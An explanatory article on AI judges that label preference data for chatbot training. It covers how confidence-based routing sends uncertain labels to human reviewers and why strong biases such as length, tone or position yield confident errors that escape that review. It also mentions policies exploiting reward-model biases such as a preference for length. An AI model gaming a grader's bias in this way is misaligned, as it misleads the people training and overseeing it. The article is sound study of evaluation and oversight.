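# Confident errors by AI judges and why routing by uncertainty misses them

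## How an AI judge labels comparisons and which ones reach a human

An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller model built only to score text, that decides which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers use AI judges to label the examples that chatbots are trained on to give good answers, a job that paid human annotators used to do. Many developers now have the AI judge label every example and attach a confidence to each label, and people review only the low-confidence labels. This saves most of the human effort and catches a good share of the judge's mistakes, but it misses the high-confidence ones because no person reviews them.

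### The pipeline, step by step

1. A model writes two answers to a prompt, say a question about why bread goes stale. The prompt and its two answers make one comparison.
2. The developer gives the judge a written principle, or a longer rubric, to decide by. Anthropic (2023) published a list of short ones, including "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible."
3. The judge returns a verdict (A or B) and a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the chance that the verdict is right.
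4. The developer has set a routing threshold, for instance 0.9. A verdict at or above it becomes a kept label and enters the training data without human review.
5. A comparison below the threshold joins a queue for human annotators, whose choice replaces the judge's. They do better not to see the judge's verdict first. Schroeder and colleagues (2025), whose study *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reviews, found that people who see a model's label tend to defer to it.
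6. Kept labels and human labels go into one dataset.
7. The developer trains a reward model on that dataset. It learns to give any answer a score, with winners scoring above losers.
8. The policy, which is the model that will eventually talk to users, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Some judges also score each answer separately instead of comparing answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and these scores determine which answer is preferred.

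### Why people still label the hard cases

The main attraction of AI judges is price. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of having a model or people make 19,500 judgments on pairs of answers. A cheap commercial model would finish in under an hour for less than $7. Based on typical pay and reading speed, human annotators would need an estimated 100 days and $82,000. Large developers already rely on such labels. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude produces for later versions.

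The argument for keeping human labellers is that AI judges do well on easy pairs but make mistakes on fine distinctions, which are often what a developer is trying to teach. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Microsoft to address this. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the labelled loser. People review pairs with a tiny or negative gap and correct the labels, the reward model trains again, and the process repeats. On two public datasets, this matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. *Double Triangle Annotation* calls confidence-based review the dominant way of combining human and AI labels, and cites reported savings of 50 to 96%.

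*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence threshold on JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, against $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6. The study kept JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6, which here takes the place of the human. GPT-6 received 31.5% of the 1,610 pairs, and these included 85% of JEV's errors. The combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone (93.4% against 92.5%) and cost 41% as much.

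Results are similar when the flagged verdicts go to people. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, estimated confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its intermediate steps support its conclusion. They tested this on rubrics that the job site Indeed uses to check AI-written text, which are yes-or-no checks on single texts rather than comparisons, but the routing is the same. On three of the rubrics, flagging 17–23% of verdicts for human review caught 71–88% of the errors.

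### Where the confidence comes from

Developers can get a confidence score from a judge in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a judge can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another.

The oldest is token probability. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. If the judge answers with a single letter, the probability of "A" can serve as its confidence in A. With a reward model the equivalent is the gap between two scores, which the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability:

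P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. For language-model judges, the signal is often missing or useless. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 mini gave its verdict in the structured format that automated systems use, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, whether the verdict was right or wrong. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude has never exposed token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

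The remaining signal is stated confidence, a number the judge writes down, such as 85 out of 100. Hsiao found that it has become the better signal on recent GPT models, despite older advice to distrust it, at least when the prompt warns against overconfidence and makes the judge argue both sides first. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, took stated confidence at face value and got a much worse result. Lail asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description carried no information and 0.4 when it offered only a weak hint, although the model's actual error was nearly the same in both cases. Predicting dice rolls differs from judging prose, and the prompts differed too, so the two results can both be correct. Still, a developer cannot assume that stated confidence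 reflects how likely the judge is to be right.

A third signal is agreement over repeated runs. The developer asks the judge the same question several times and uses the share of matching verdicts as the confidence. Agreement of this general kind is informative. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three AI votes on a pair matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when unanimous and 57.9% when split. But agreement provides little information when a judge's verdicts barely vary. Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests to JEV and no verdict changed, though JEV is wrong on more than a fifth of JudgeBench, a set of hard correctness questions.

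The last is whether the verdict stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped. A verdict that flips deserves little trust. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, Feng and colleagues found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Newer judges can be far more consistent. Li and colleagues, using different pairs, found that GPT-6 flipped on 1.5% or fewer. Swapping exposes a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for longer answers, because each answer stays the same length in either position.

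### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, 90% of its verdicts at confidence 0.9 are right, 70% at 0.7, and so on. Coverage is the share of comparisons whose labels the developer keeps. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident verdicts are more often right, also lowers the error rate among the kept labels. Developers can use statistical methods to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. In one test by Li and colleagues, a threshold of 0.9 gave JEV 77% coverage over 4,850 judgments, and 94.7% of the kept verdicts agreed with the benchmark.

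Those averages can hide a high error rate in one slice, meaning a group of comparisons that share some feature. At the same threshold of 0.9, JEV's kept verdicts were wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was the more elaborately written one, and on 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was. This is partly because any bias that pushes a verdict toward one answer can also raise the confidence in that verdict.

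### A router that measures distance from its training data

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a router with a different notion of uncertainty. The first judge is a reward model that reads both answers together. It is based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and learned from 6,766 human-labelled pairs. For each new pair it computes two quantities. One, g, is the estimated difference in quality. The other, u, measures how far the pair lies from the training data:

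u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers the model uses to represent the pair, Σ is a matrix that is small in directions the training pairs covered well, and λ is a scaling constant. A pair similar to the training pairs has u close to 1. When u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

The router does not use g to choose where to send a pair. A small g may only mean that people would disagree about which answer is better, and a stronger judge cannot settle that disagreement. A large u means that the reward model lacks relevant training, which a stronger judge may have.

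The researchers tested the router on RewardBench, a general set of labelled pairs, and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers to test whether style misleads the judge. In RM-Bench's hard subset, the worse answer always has the more elaborate style. The router sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, the researchers also sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

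| Accuracy (%) | Reward model alone | Random routing | Uncertainty routing | DeepSeek-R1 on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Routing by uncertainty beats routing at random in every row, and on RewardBench it achieves most of the improvement available from the stronger judge. On RM-Bench's hard subset, in the last row, the router ends 13.6 points below DeepSeek-R1, compared with only 0.4 points on the easy subset (93.6% against 94.0%). So the pairs the router keeps still include many errors that the second judge would have corrected, mostly where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

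The researchers also trained policies with the router running live. Routing 18.3% of pairs modestly improved the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. It was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% with no routing and 28.5% with about as many pairs routed at random. The researchers suggest that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead.

### Ten thousand comparisons

For example, a developer might have 10,000 comparisons. The judge's confidence reaches the threshold on 8,000 of them, so coverage is 80%. The other 2,000 go to people, and this example assumes their labels are correct.

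| | Comparisons | Judge's errors | Errors after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Sent to humans | 2,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,100 | 400 |

The example's figures are invented but plausible. On one Indeed rubric, Qi and colleagues flagged 17.6% of verdicts and caught 71.1% of the errors, and 95.3% of the unflagged verdicts were correct. The corresponding shares in the example are 20%, 64% and 95%.

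Routing removes 700 of the 1,100 errors here and cuts the error rate from 11% to 4%, with a fifth of the human work that full review would take. Sending annotators 2,000 comparisons chosen at random would have removed about 220 errors. The 400 errors that remain are all confident errors, meaning kept labels that the relevant humans would have reversed. The pipeline gives the developer no sign of them, because annotators see only the 2,000 routed comparisons, and the 700 verdicts they overturn there can't be used to tell how many of the other 8,000 are wrong.

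The assumption that humans are right overstates their reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Some of the 400 would therefore be matters of taste that the same person might decide differently a week later. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the judge's errors.

How much the 400 errors matter depends on whether they are random. Random errors favour either answer regardless of its features, so they partly cancel over many labels, though the reward model still needs more data to compensate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and reward models of different sizes still followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model that scored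 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels randomised and 75.7% with half.

Bias, unlike noise, moves verdicts in a fixed direction because of a feature other than the quality being judged, such as length. More data makes a bias easier for the reward model to learn. Suppose that two kinds of answer are equally good, so that each should win half the time, but a bias lifts one of them to 53%. (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a shift of this size for biased human raters.) With 100 labels, the chance variation is about 5 percentage points, which hides the shift. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the reward model can easily learn the 3-point advantage. The damage also depends on whether the policy can exploit what the reward model has learned, as any policy can exploit a preference for length by writing longer answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),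 a review of training with faulty graders, concludes that systematic errors a policy cannot turn into reward behave much like noise.

Suppose all 400 confident errors fall on pairs whose answers differ in length. If the errors are unrelated to length, about 200 wrongly favour the longer answer and 200 the shorter, so they have almost no net effect on a reward model's preference for length. If the judge has a length bias, the split might be 350 to 50 at the same 4% error rate, leaving a surplus of 300 wrong labels that favour longer answers.

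## Why a judge's confidence does not reveal its bias

A judge's confidence reflects how far its scores favour one answer over the other. Either a real difference in quality or a bias can make the scores differ, and the confidence looks the same in both cases. A weak bias often leaves the judge unsure, so a person reviews the comparison, but a strong bias makes the judge confident in the wrong answer, and the developer keeps the judge's label.

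### A bias added to the score gap

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B. Let q be the true quality gap, positive when A is better and negative when B is. Let b be the push that a bias adds toward A, for instance because A is longer. The judge's score gap is then

d = q + b

The judge picks A if d is positive and B if it is negative. Its confidence depends only on the size of d:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−|d|)

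This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to whichever answer the judge picks. If b is 0 and people's choices follow the same formula, the judge is perfectly calibrated.

Now take a pair where B is somewhat better (q = −1) and a routing threshold of 0.9.

| Push toward A (b) | Score gap (d) | Verdict | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | B, right | 0.73 | Goes to a human |
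| 1 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 | Goes to a human |
| 2 | 1 | A, wrong | 0.73 | Goes to a human |
| 3 | 2 | A, wrong | 0.88 | Goes to a human |
| 4 | 3 | A, wrong | 0.95 | Label kept |

As the bias grows, the judge's confidence falls until the bias cancels the quality gap, then rises again in favor of the wrong verdict. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, so on this pair a bias between 1 and 3.2 causes an error that a human can correct, and a bias above 3.2 causes a confident error. Routing therefore catches errors from weak biases but misses those from strong ones. In the last row, the judge's confidence is 0.95 for a verdict that people would share only 27% of the time.

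A strong bias also keeps close pairs from human review. With the push fixed at 4, the judge is confidently wrong whenever B is better by less than 1.8, and an unbiased judge would have sent all of those pairs to a person. The annotators instead see pairs where B is better by 1.8 to 6.2, because there the quality gap roughly offsets the bias. In the pairs they see where B leads by more than 4, the judge already has the right answer and the human only confirms it.

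Rescaling the confidence doesn't reveal the bias. A pair with q = 3 and no bias has d = 3, and so does a pair with q = −1 and a bias of 4. Both get a confidence of 0.95, and any other formula that uses only d will also give them equal confidence. A higher threshold could send both to a human, but it would lower coverage. Telling them apart requires information besides the score, such as the lengths of the two answers or a human label.

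Real biases won't add up this neatly, but experiments support the general picture. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from plain error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer. They took human-labelled pairs and added irrelevant cues that might lead a judge to reject the better answer, such as a citation or a confident tone in the worse one. For the rewritten pairs, a stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. The cues changed 1,087 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. Random variation would have produced a more even split. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the split was much closer, at 384 to 291.

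Zhou and colleagues also measured the score gaps of reward models directly. The better answer's average lead shrank from 4.36 to 4.01 in one Skywork model and from 9.15 to 8.54 in another. In the formula, these are average pushes of about 0.35 and 0.6, far too small to reverse the verdict on a typical pair. Yet about 11% of each model's correct verdicts flipped, so either the push varies a lot from pair to pair or many of the pairs were close to begin with.

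### What each confidence signal can expose

Repeated runs measure noise. Let the gap be d = q + b + e, where e is a random amount that changes from run to run while b stays the same. If e has a standard deviation of 1, an unbiased judge gives its usual verdict on the example pair in 84% of runs, and a judge with a push of 4 gives its wrong one in 99.9%, so the biased judge looks more dependable.

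Averaging the gap over both orders of the answers cancels a bias toward whichever answer comes first, but leaves b unchanged. If p is the size of that bias, the gap is q + b + p when A comes first and q + b − p when A comes second, so the average is q + b.

| Signal | What it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or score gap | Close pairs, including those where a bias nearly cancels the quality gap | Any bias strong enough to decide the pair clearly |
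| Stated confidence | Difficulty that the model recognises and reports accurately | The same strong biases, and errors in the self-report |
| Repeated runs | Random variation | Any bias that is the same in every run |
| Order swap | Position bias | Biases about length, authorship, stated views and values |

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length, and it also doesn't change whether the judge's own model wrote one of them, whether an answer agrees with an opinion in the prompt, or whether it fits the judge's values. Developers can delete some cues before judging. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) recommend removing model names, vote counts and claims about what most people prefer. But developers can't remove an answer's length or values without changing the answer itself.

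### Position bias

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert labels. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, by 19.2, so Qwen picked one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

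Stronger judges generally have less position bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and 12–15% for the much stronger MiniMax models. Lukassen and colleagues count how many more verdicts change after a swap than after resending the same prompt. They found 37 more per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for five language models from 2026.

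The bias reappears in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that, like JEV, returns only probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that swapping the order changed between 8 and 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, even though the prompt told the models to ignore the order.

A swap changes the verdict only when p is larger than the rest of the gap, so flips should be more common on close pairs. This mostly held in Norman and colleagues' study, where the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less on JudgeBench. Flips should also come with low confidence, as Li and colleagues found for JEV. Its verdict flipped on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or more on only 3 of those 95.

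Position bias is therefore relatively easy to handle. A confidence threshold already catches most of the verdicts that position bias flips, at least for JEV, and a developer can remove the rest by asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. This doubles the number of judge calls. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only one of the eight models clearly improved.

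### Judges that repeat themselves

Position bias is easy to measure, so we can use it to test directly whether a judge that gives consistent verdicts is also unbiased. Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of their judges three to five times on the same items and computed test–retest reliability, a score that is 1 when a judge always repeats its verdict. Before testing the newest models, they predicted that at least one judge would have both a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

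Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the judges, 0.992, and also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988. A developer who used agreement over repeated runs as the confidence signal would have kept nearly all of Qwen's labels, even though Qwen picked the right answer on JudgeBench only 64.5% of the time, where guessing gets 50%.

The result shows that repeatability is no evidence against bias, but two judges out of 16 don't show that repeatable judges tend to be biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a reliability of 0.977 and a position bias of only 0.038. Repeatability was also high partly because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. Studies they cite found that the share of repeated verdicts can fall from above 95% to as low as 70% at a temperature of 1.

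Running the same judge more times wouldn't change this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that votes from the same model have a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent votes, and ten votes with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much as 1.4.

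### Stated confidence against known answers

A judge's confidence is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer for certain. Lail's dice experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the odds. The experiment used 500 three-sided dice, and the written descriptions gave one of four amounts of information, from none to strong. The model predicted how often each side would come up in 100 rolls. Lail scored the prediction by its total distance from the true odds, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 2.

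The model tended to be slightly more confident where it was more wrong, with a rank correlation of +0.22 between stated confidence and error. With strong descriptions, its predictions were almost exactly right (average error 0.007), but its confidence averaged only 14.8 out of 100. Its confidence averaged 91 with uninformative descriptions, where the error was 0.53. Sending the least confident predictions to an expert worked no better than choosing which ones to send at random.

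Rewording the question didn't reveal the problem either. Lail asked it in three different wordings, and on the uninformative descriptions the predictions agreed to about the fourth decimal place. The model had predicted equal odds for each side, and it may have been reporting its confidence that this was a sensible guess, which it was. The average of 0.4 on weak hints is also suspiciously low, and the model may sometimes have answered on a scale from 0 to 1. Either explanation would make the model's answers more reasonable, but a router that interprets the number literally would still make the same mistakes.

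Lail then used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the model had to predict how their answers split. Its average error was 0.458, while two random halves of the same annotators differ by 0.158. The model's confidence averaged 90.3. Its error tended to be lower when its confidence was higher, but the correlation of −0.13 was too weak to be useful.

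*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on choosing the better of two answers, using the 350 JudgeBench pairs. It measured confidence by the judge's own statement, by ten repeated runs and, where available, by token probability. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 percentage points with stated confidence, 47 with repeated runs and 45 with token probability. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the most accurate judges, the gap was about 12 points with stated confidence.

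The larger gaps are probably overestimates. Some judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, down to 20% for Mistral-Nemo, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. On the same benchmark, Norman and colleagues measured higher accuracy than Tian and colleagues for both GPT-4o (66.7% versus 49.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (80.4% versus 39.4%). Even with the higher accuracy, GPT-4o would still be overconfident by more than 20 points on all three signals.

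General overconfidence is easier to fix than bias. If a judge's 0.9 verdicts are right 75% of the time, a developer with some labelled examples can lower 0.9 to 0.75. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a statistical model that combined several judges gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 87% of JudgeBench items, but only 77.7% of those verdicts were right. Recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 1.5 points. But recalibration corrects an average. As the two pairs with d = 3 show, it can't separate a confident verdict that is right from one that a bias has produced.

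### Calibrated, consistent and still biased

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-calibrated judges are less biased. They gave their eight typed decision models 13,251 prompts in which they had added or changed a cue, such as an invented citation or an emotional tone. They counted a model as biased on a test if the cue changed at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, allowing for statistical error. Six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt twice. Each of the eight was biased on between three and eight of the twelve tests.

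Better-calibrated models were not less biased. On everyday user questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 7 points for the model D1 to 25 points for Solar Decide. D1 also repeated 99.8% of its verdicts, but an emotional tone changed 35 in 100 more than expected by chance. Solar showed bias on the fewest tests, partly because its verdicts varied so much that several results were unclear. With only eight models, a modest relationship between calibration and bias could have gone unnoticed. One reason not to expect a relationship is that the researchers measured calibration on the original pairs, before adding any cues.

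Confident verdicts did hold up better against most of the cues. In nine of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that models had originally given with confidence below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, when the better answer had an emotional tone, about half of the verdicts above 0.9 flipped, and the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer flipped 14% of the confident verdicts.

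These figures give the judge's confidence before the cue was added, but a router receives only the pair with the cue. In the formula, a push must exceed 2.2 to overturn a verdict held at 0.9 confidence, and 4.4 to leave the judge at least 0.9 confident in the wrong verdict, so not every flip would have become a confident error. But if tone has a similar effect on other pairs, a push of 2.2 is enough to make the judge confident that one of two equally good answers is better.

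Some of these flips may not be mistakes. In the tone test, the better answer was better because it was clearer, and rewriting it to sound angry or fearful may also have made it less clear. The rewrites came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers added no human checks beyond those its creators had reported. The citations were fake, some implausibly so, and a careful human might also mark them down.

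### Ignorance and genuine disagreement

Low confidence can also be misleading, because it can have two causes. The judge may lack information about what people would prefer, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Or its low confidence may reflect disagreement among people, for example about whether a joke is funny, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More human labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

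Lail separates the two with a standard identity:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + uncertainty about how people split

Suppose a judge predicts a 50–50 split on each of two pairs, so that each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. On the first pair, a hundred earlier labels have shown that people split evenly, so nearly the whole bit is disagreement among people and another label would add almost nothing. On the second, either 90% of people prefer A or 90% prefer B, and the judge can't tell which. About 0.47 bits are disagreement and 0.53 are the judge's ignorance, so a few labels would probably show which option most people prefer. A router that uses only total uncertainty treats the two pairs alike, and can send experts pairs that are matters of taste. This is also why Xu and colleagues' router in the previous section ignored small quality gaps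 and used distance from the training data.

Lail tested this on ChaosNLI. Each sentence pair started with 0 to 10 of its human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the pairs for more labelling. The table shows how much total error the new labels removed.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
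| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Total uncertainty and stated confidence did no better than chance. Lail's estimate of ignorance did much better, but so did picking the pairs with the fewest labels. The model was about equally unfamiliar with every pair, so the estimate mostly followed the label counts. A comparison Lail planned in advance, using a closely related measure, was inconclusive. The experiment supports the warning about total uncertainty better than it supports the proposed replacement.

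A developer who separated the two perfectly would still not have measured bias, because a judge can be confident but wrong about a pair on which people agree. Lail's method can detect this because it uses human labels to estimate how far to trust the judge on different kinds of item. To catch a length bias, it would need length among the features it uses to distinguish those kinds, and Lail did not include it.

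### How well confidence ranks errors

Confidence can still help identify wrong verdicts. A common measure of how well it does this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues found a value of 0.84 for JEV on pairs of answers written in a similar style.

Confidence can also match human preferences reasonably well on average. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages score gaps over both orders, then converts them into probabilities with the same kind of formula as above, using human votes to set the scale. The probabilities were approximately calibrated for most of the judges and datasets tested. But the method fits one scale for each judge and dataset, so it can't correct a bias that affects only some of the pairs.

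Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found that its agreement with humans did not always rise with its confidence. This held whether they measured confidence by token probability or by prompting the model to imitate several different annotators. Raising the confidence threshold therefore does not always make the kept labels more accurate.

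A more accurate judge's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to its errors, either. On Li and colleagues' preference pairs, 12–21% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6, which is more accurate overall. Routing only judgments with confidence below 0.9 would therefore miss a larger share of GPT-6's errors.

Confidence is least useful for finding errors when style and quality conflict. On pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, JEV's score on the ranking measure fell from 0.84 to 0.76. That is still well above chance, and routing catches many of these errors. On ordinary prose with no reference text to check against, every language-model judge that Li and colleagues tested was confident but close to guessing, so a confidence threshold there would keep many labels that are little better than random.

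## What statistical guarantees on confident labels promise

Even when a judge's confidence is a poor guide on some comparisons, a developer can limit the share of kept labels that are wrong. People label a random sample of comparisons, called a calibration set. The developer counts the judge's errors at each confidence level and picks a routing threshold where errors are rare enough. Statistical methods can turn this into a guarantee, for instance that at most 10% of kept labels are wrong. The guarantee covers errors from bias too, because the count includes errors of every kind. But it limits only the average error rate, so most of the errors can fall in one slice of the comparisons.

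### Choosing a threshold from human labels

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, call a judge with a routing threshold a selective evaluator. It abstains when its confidence is below the threshold. The developer chooses two numbers. One, α, is the largest acceptable error rate among kept labels. The other, δ, is the acceptable chance of ending up above that rate because the calibration set happened to be a lucky sample. The aim is that

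P(the verdict matches the human label, given that it is kept) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The observed error rate may be low by luck, so the method uses an upper confidence bound instead. If the judge made k errors on n kept calibration comparisons, the bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ.

Suppose a calibration set has 500 comparisons, and α and δ are both 0.1.

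| Threshold | Kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 350 | 32 | 9.1% | 11.4% |

The method starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the bound on the error rate exceeds 10%. Here that happens at 0.85, so the method uses 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 is below 10%, but a true rate of 11% could easily have produced it.

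The fixed order matters because a developer who tried many thresholds and kept the best would have many chances to pass a bad one by luck. When testing follows that order and stops at the first failure, the method can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most δ.

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but a poor signal leaves few labels above the threshold. Jung and colleagues therefore introduced simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five labelled examples from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

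This improved calibration a lot. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy fell from 19.6 percentage points with token probability to 3.9. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the gap fell from 21.7 to 9.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 37.4 to 7.5 for the much weaker Mistral 7B. When the researchers put random labels on the examples, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps were 7.9 points on TL;DR and 11.3 on AlpacaEval, so most of its gain doesn't come from imitating real people.

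Jung and colleagues also arrange judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral 7B judges first, GPT-3.5 Turbo takes the comparisons on which Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4 Turbo takes the rest. The developer sets each judge's confidence threshold using only the calibration comparisons that the earlier judges passed on, and allows each of the three judges a third of δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if each is at most α, the cascade's rate is too. The stronger judges never receive the comparisons that Mistral 7B gets wrong with high confidence, and they might make the same errors if they did.

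The researchers tested the cascade on TL;DR with a target of 90% agreement with the human majority and δ = 0.1. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration comparisons.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, every verdict kept | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold based on the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
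| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met its target about as often as promised, and using the upper bound instead of the observed error rate reduced coverage only slightly. *Trust or Escalate* also reports that agreement averaged 90.9% and never fell below 88.6% in any run, so the failures were small. Stricter targets greatly reduce coverage, which fell to 28.9% when the target was 95% agreement.

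Jung and colleagues used chatbot answers to check which comparisons the judges abstain on. People agreed with each other less on the abstained pairs (81.5%) than on the kept ones (90.2%), while the typical difference in length between the two answers was about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the method responds to real difficulty rather than surface features. The similar length differences also mean that abstention did not send people more of the pairs with very unequal lengths, which a length bias would affect most.

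### SCOPE and its error budget

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tried to keep more labels at the same target. Their judge sees each pair in both orders. If p is the average probability it gives to answer A, its uncertainty is the entropy

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The entropy s is highest, at 0.69, when the averaged probability p is 0.5, and falls to 0.20 when p is 0.95. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, p is 0.6 and s is 0.67, so its label is unlikely to be kept. Because entropy falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5, it ranks comparisons exactly as the averaged confidence does. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that biases other than position bias may persist.

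SCOPE then treats the target error rate as a budget. Each correct kept label in the calibration set adds α to the margin, and each error spends 1 − α. The threshold is acceptable if at least 1 remains:

α × (correct kept labels) − (1 − α) × (wrong kept labels) ≥ 1

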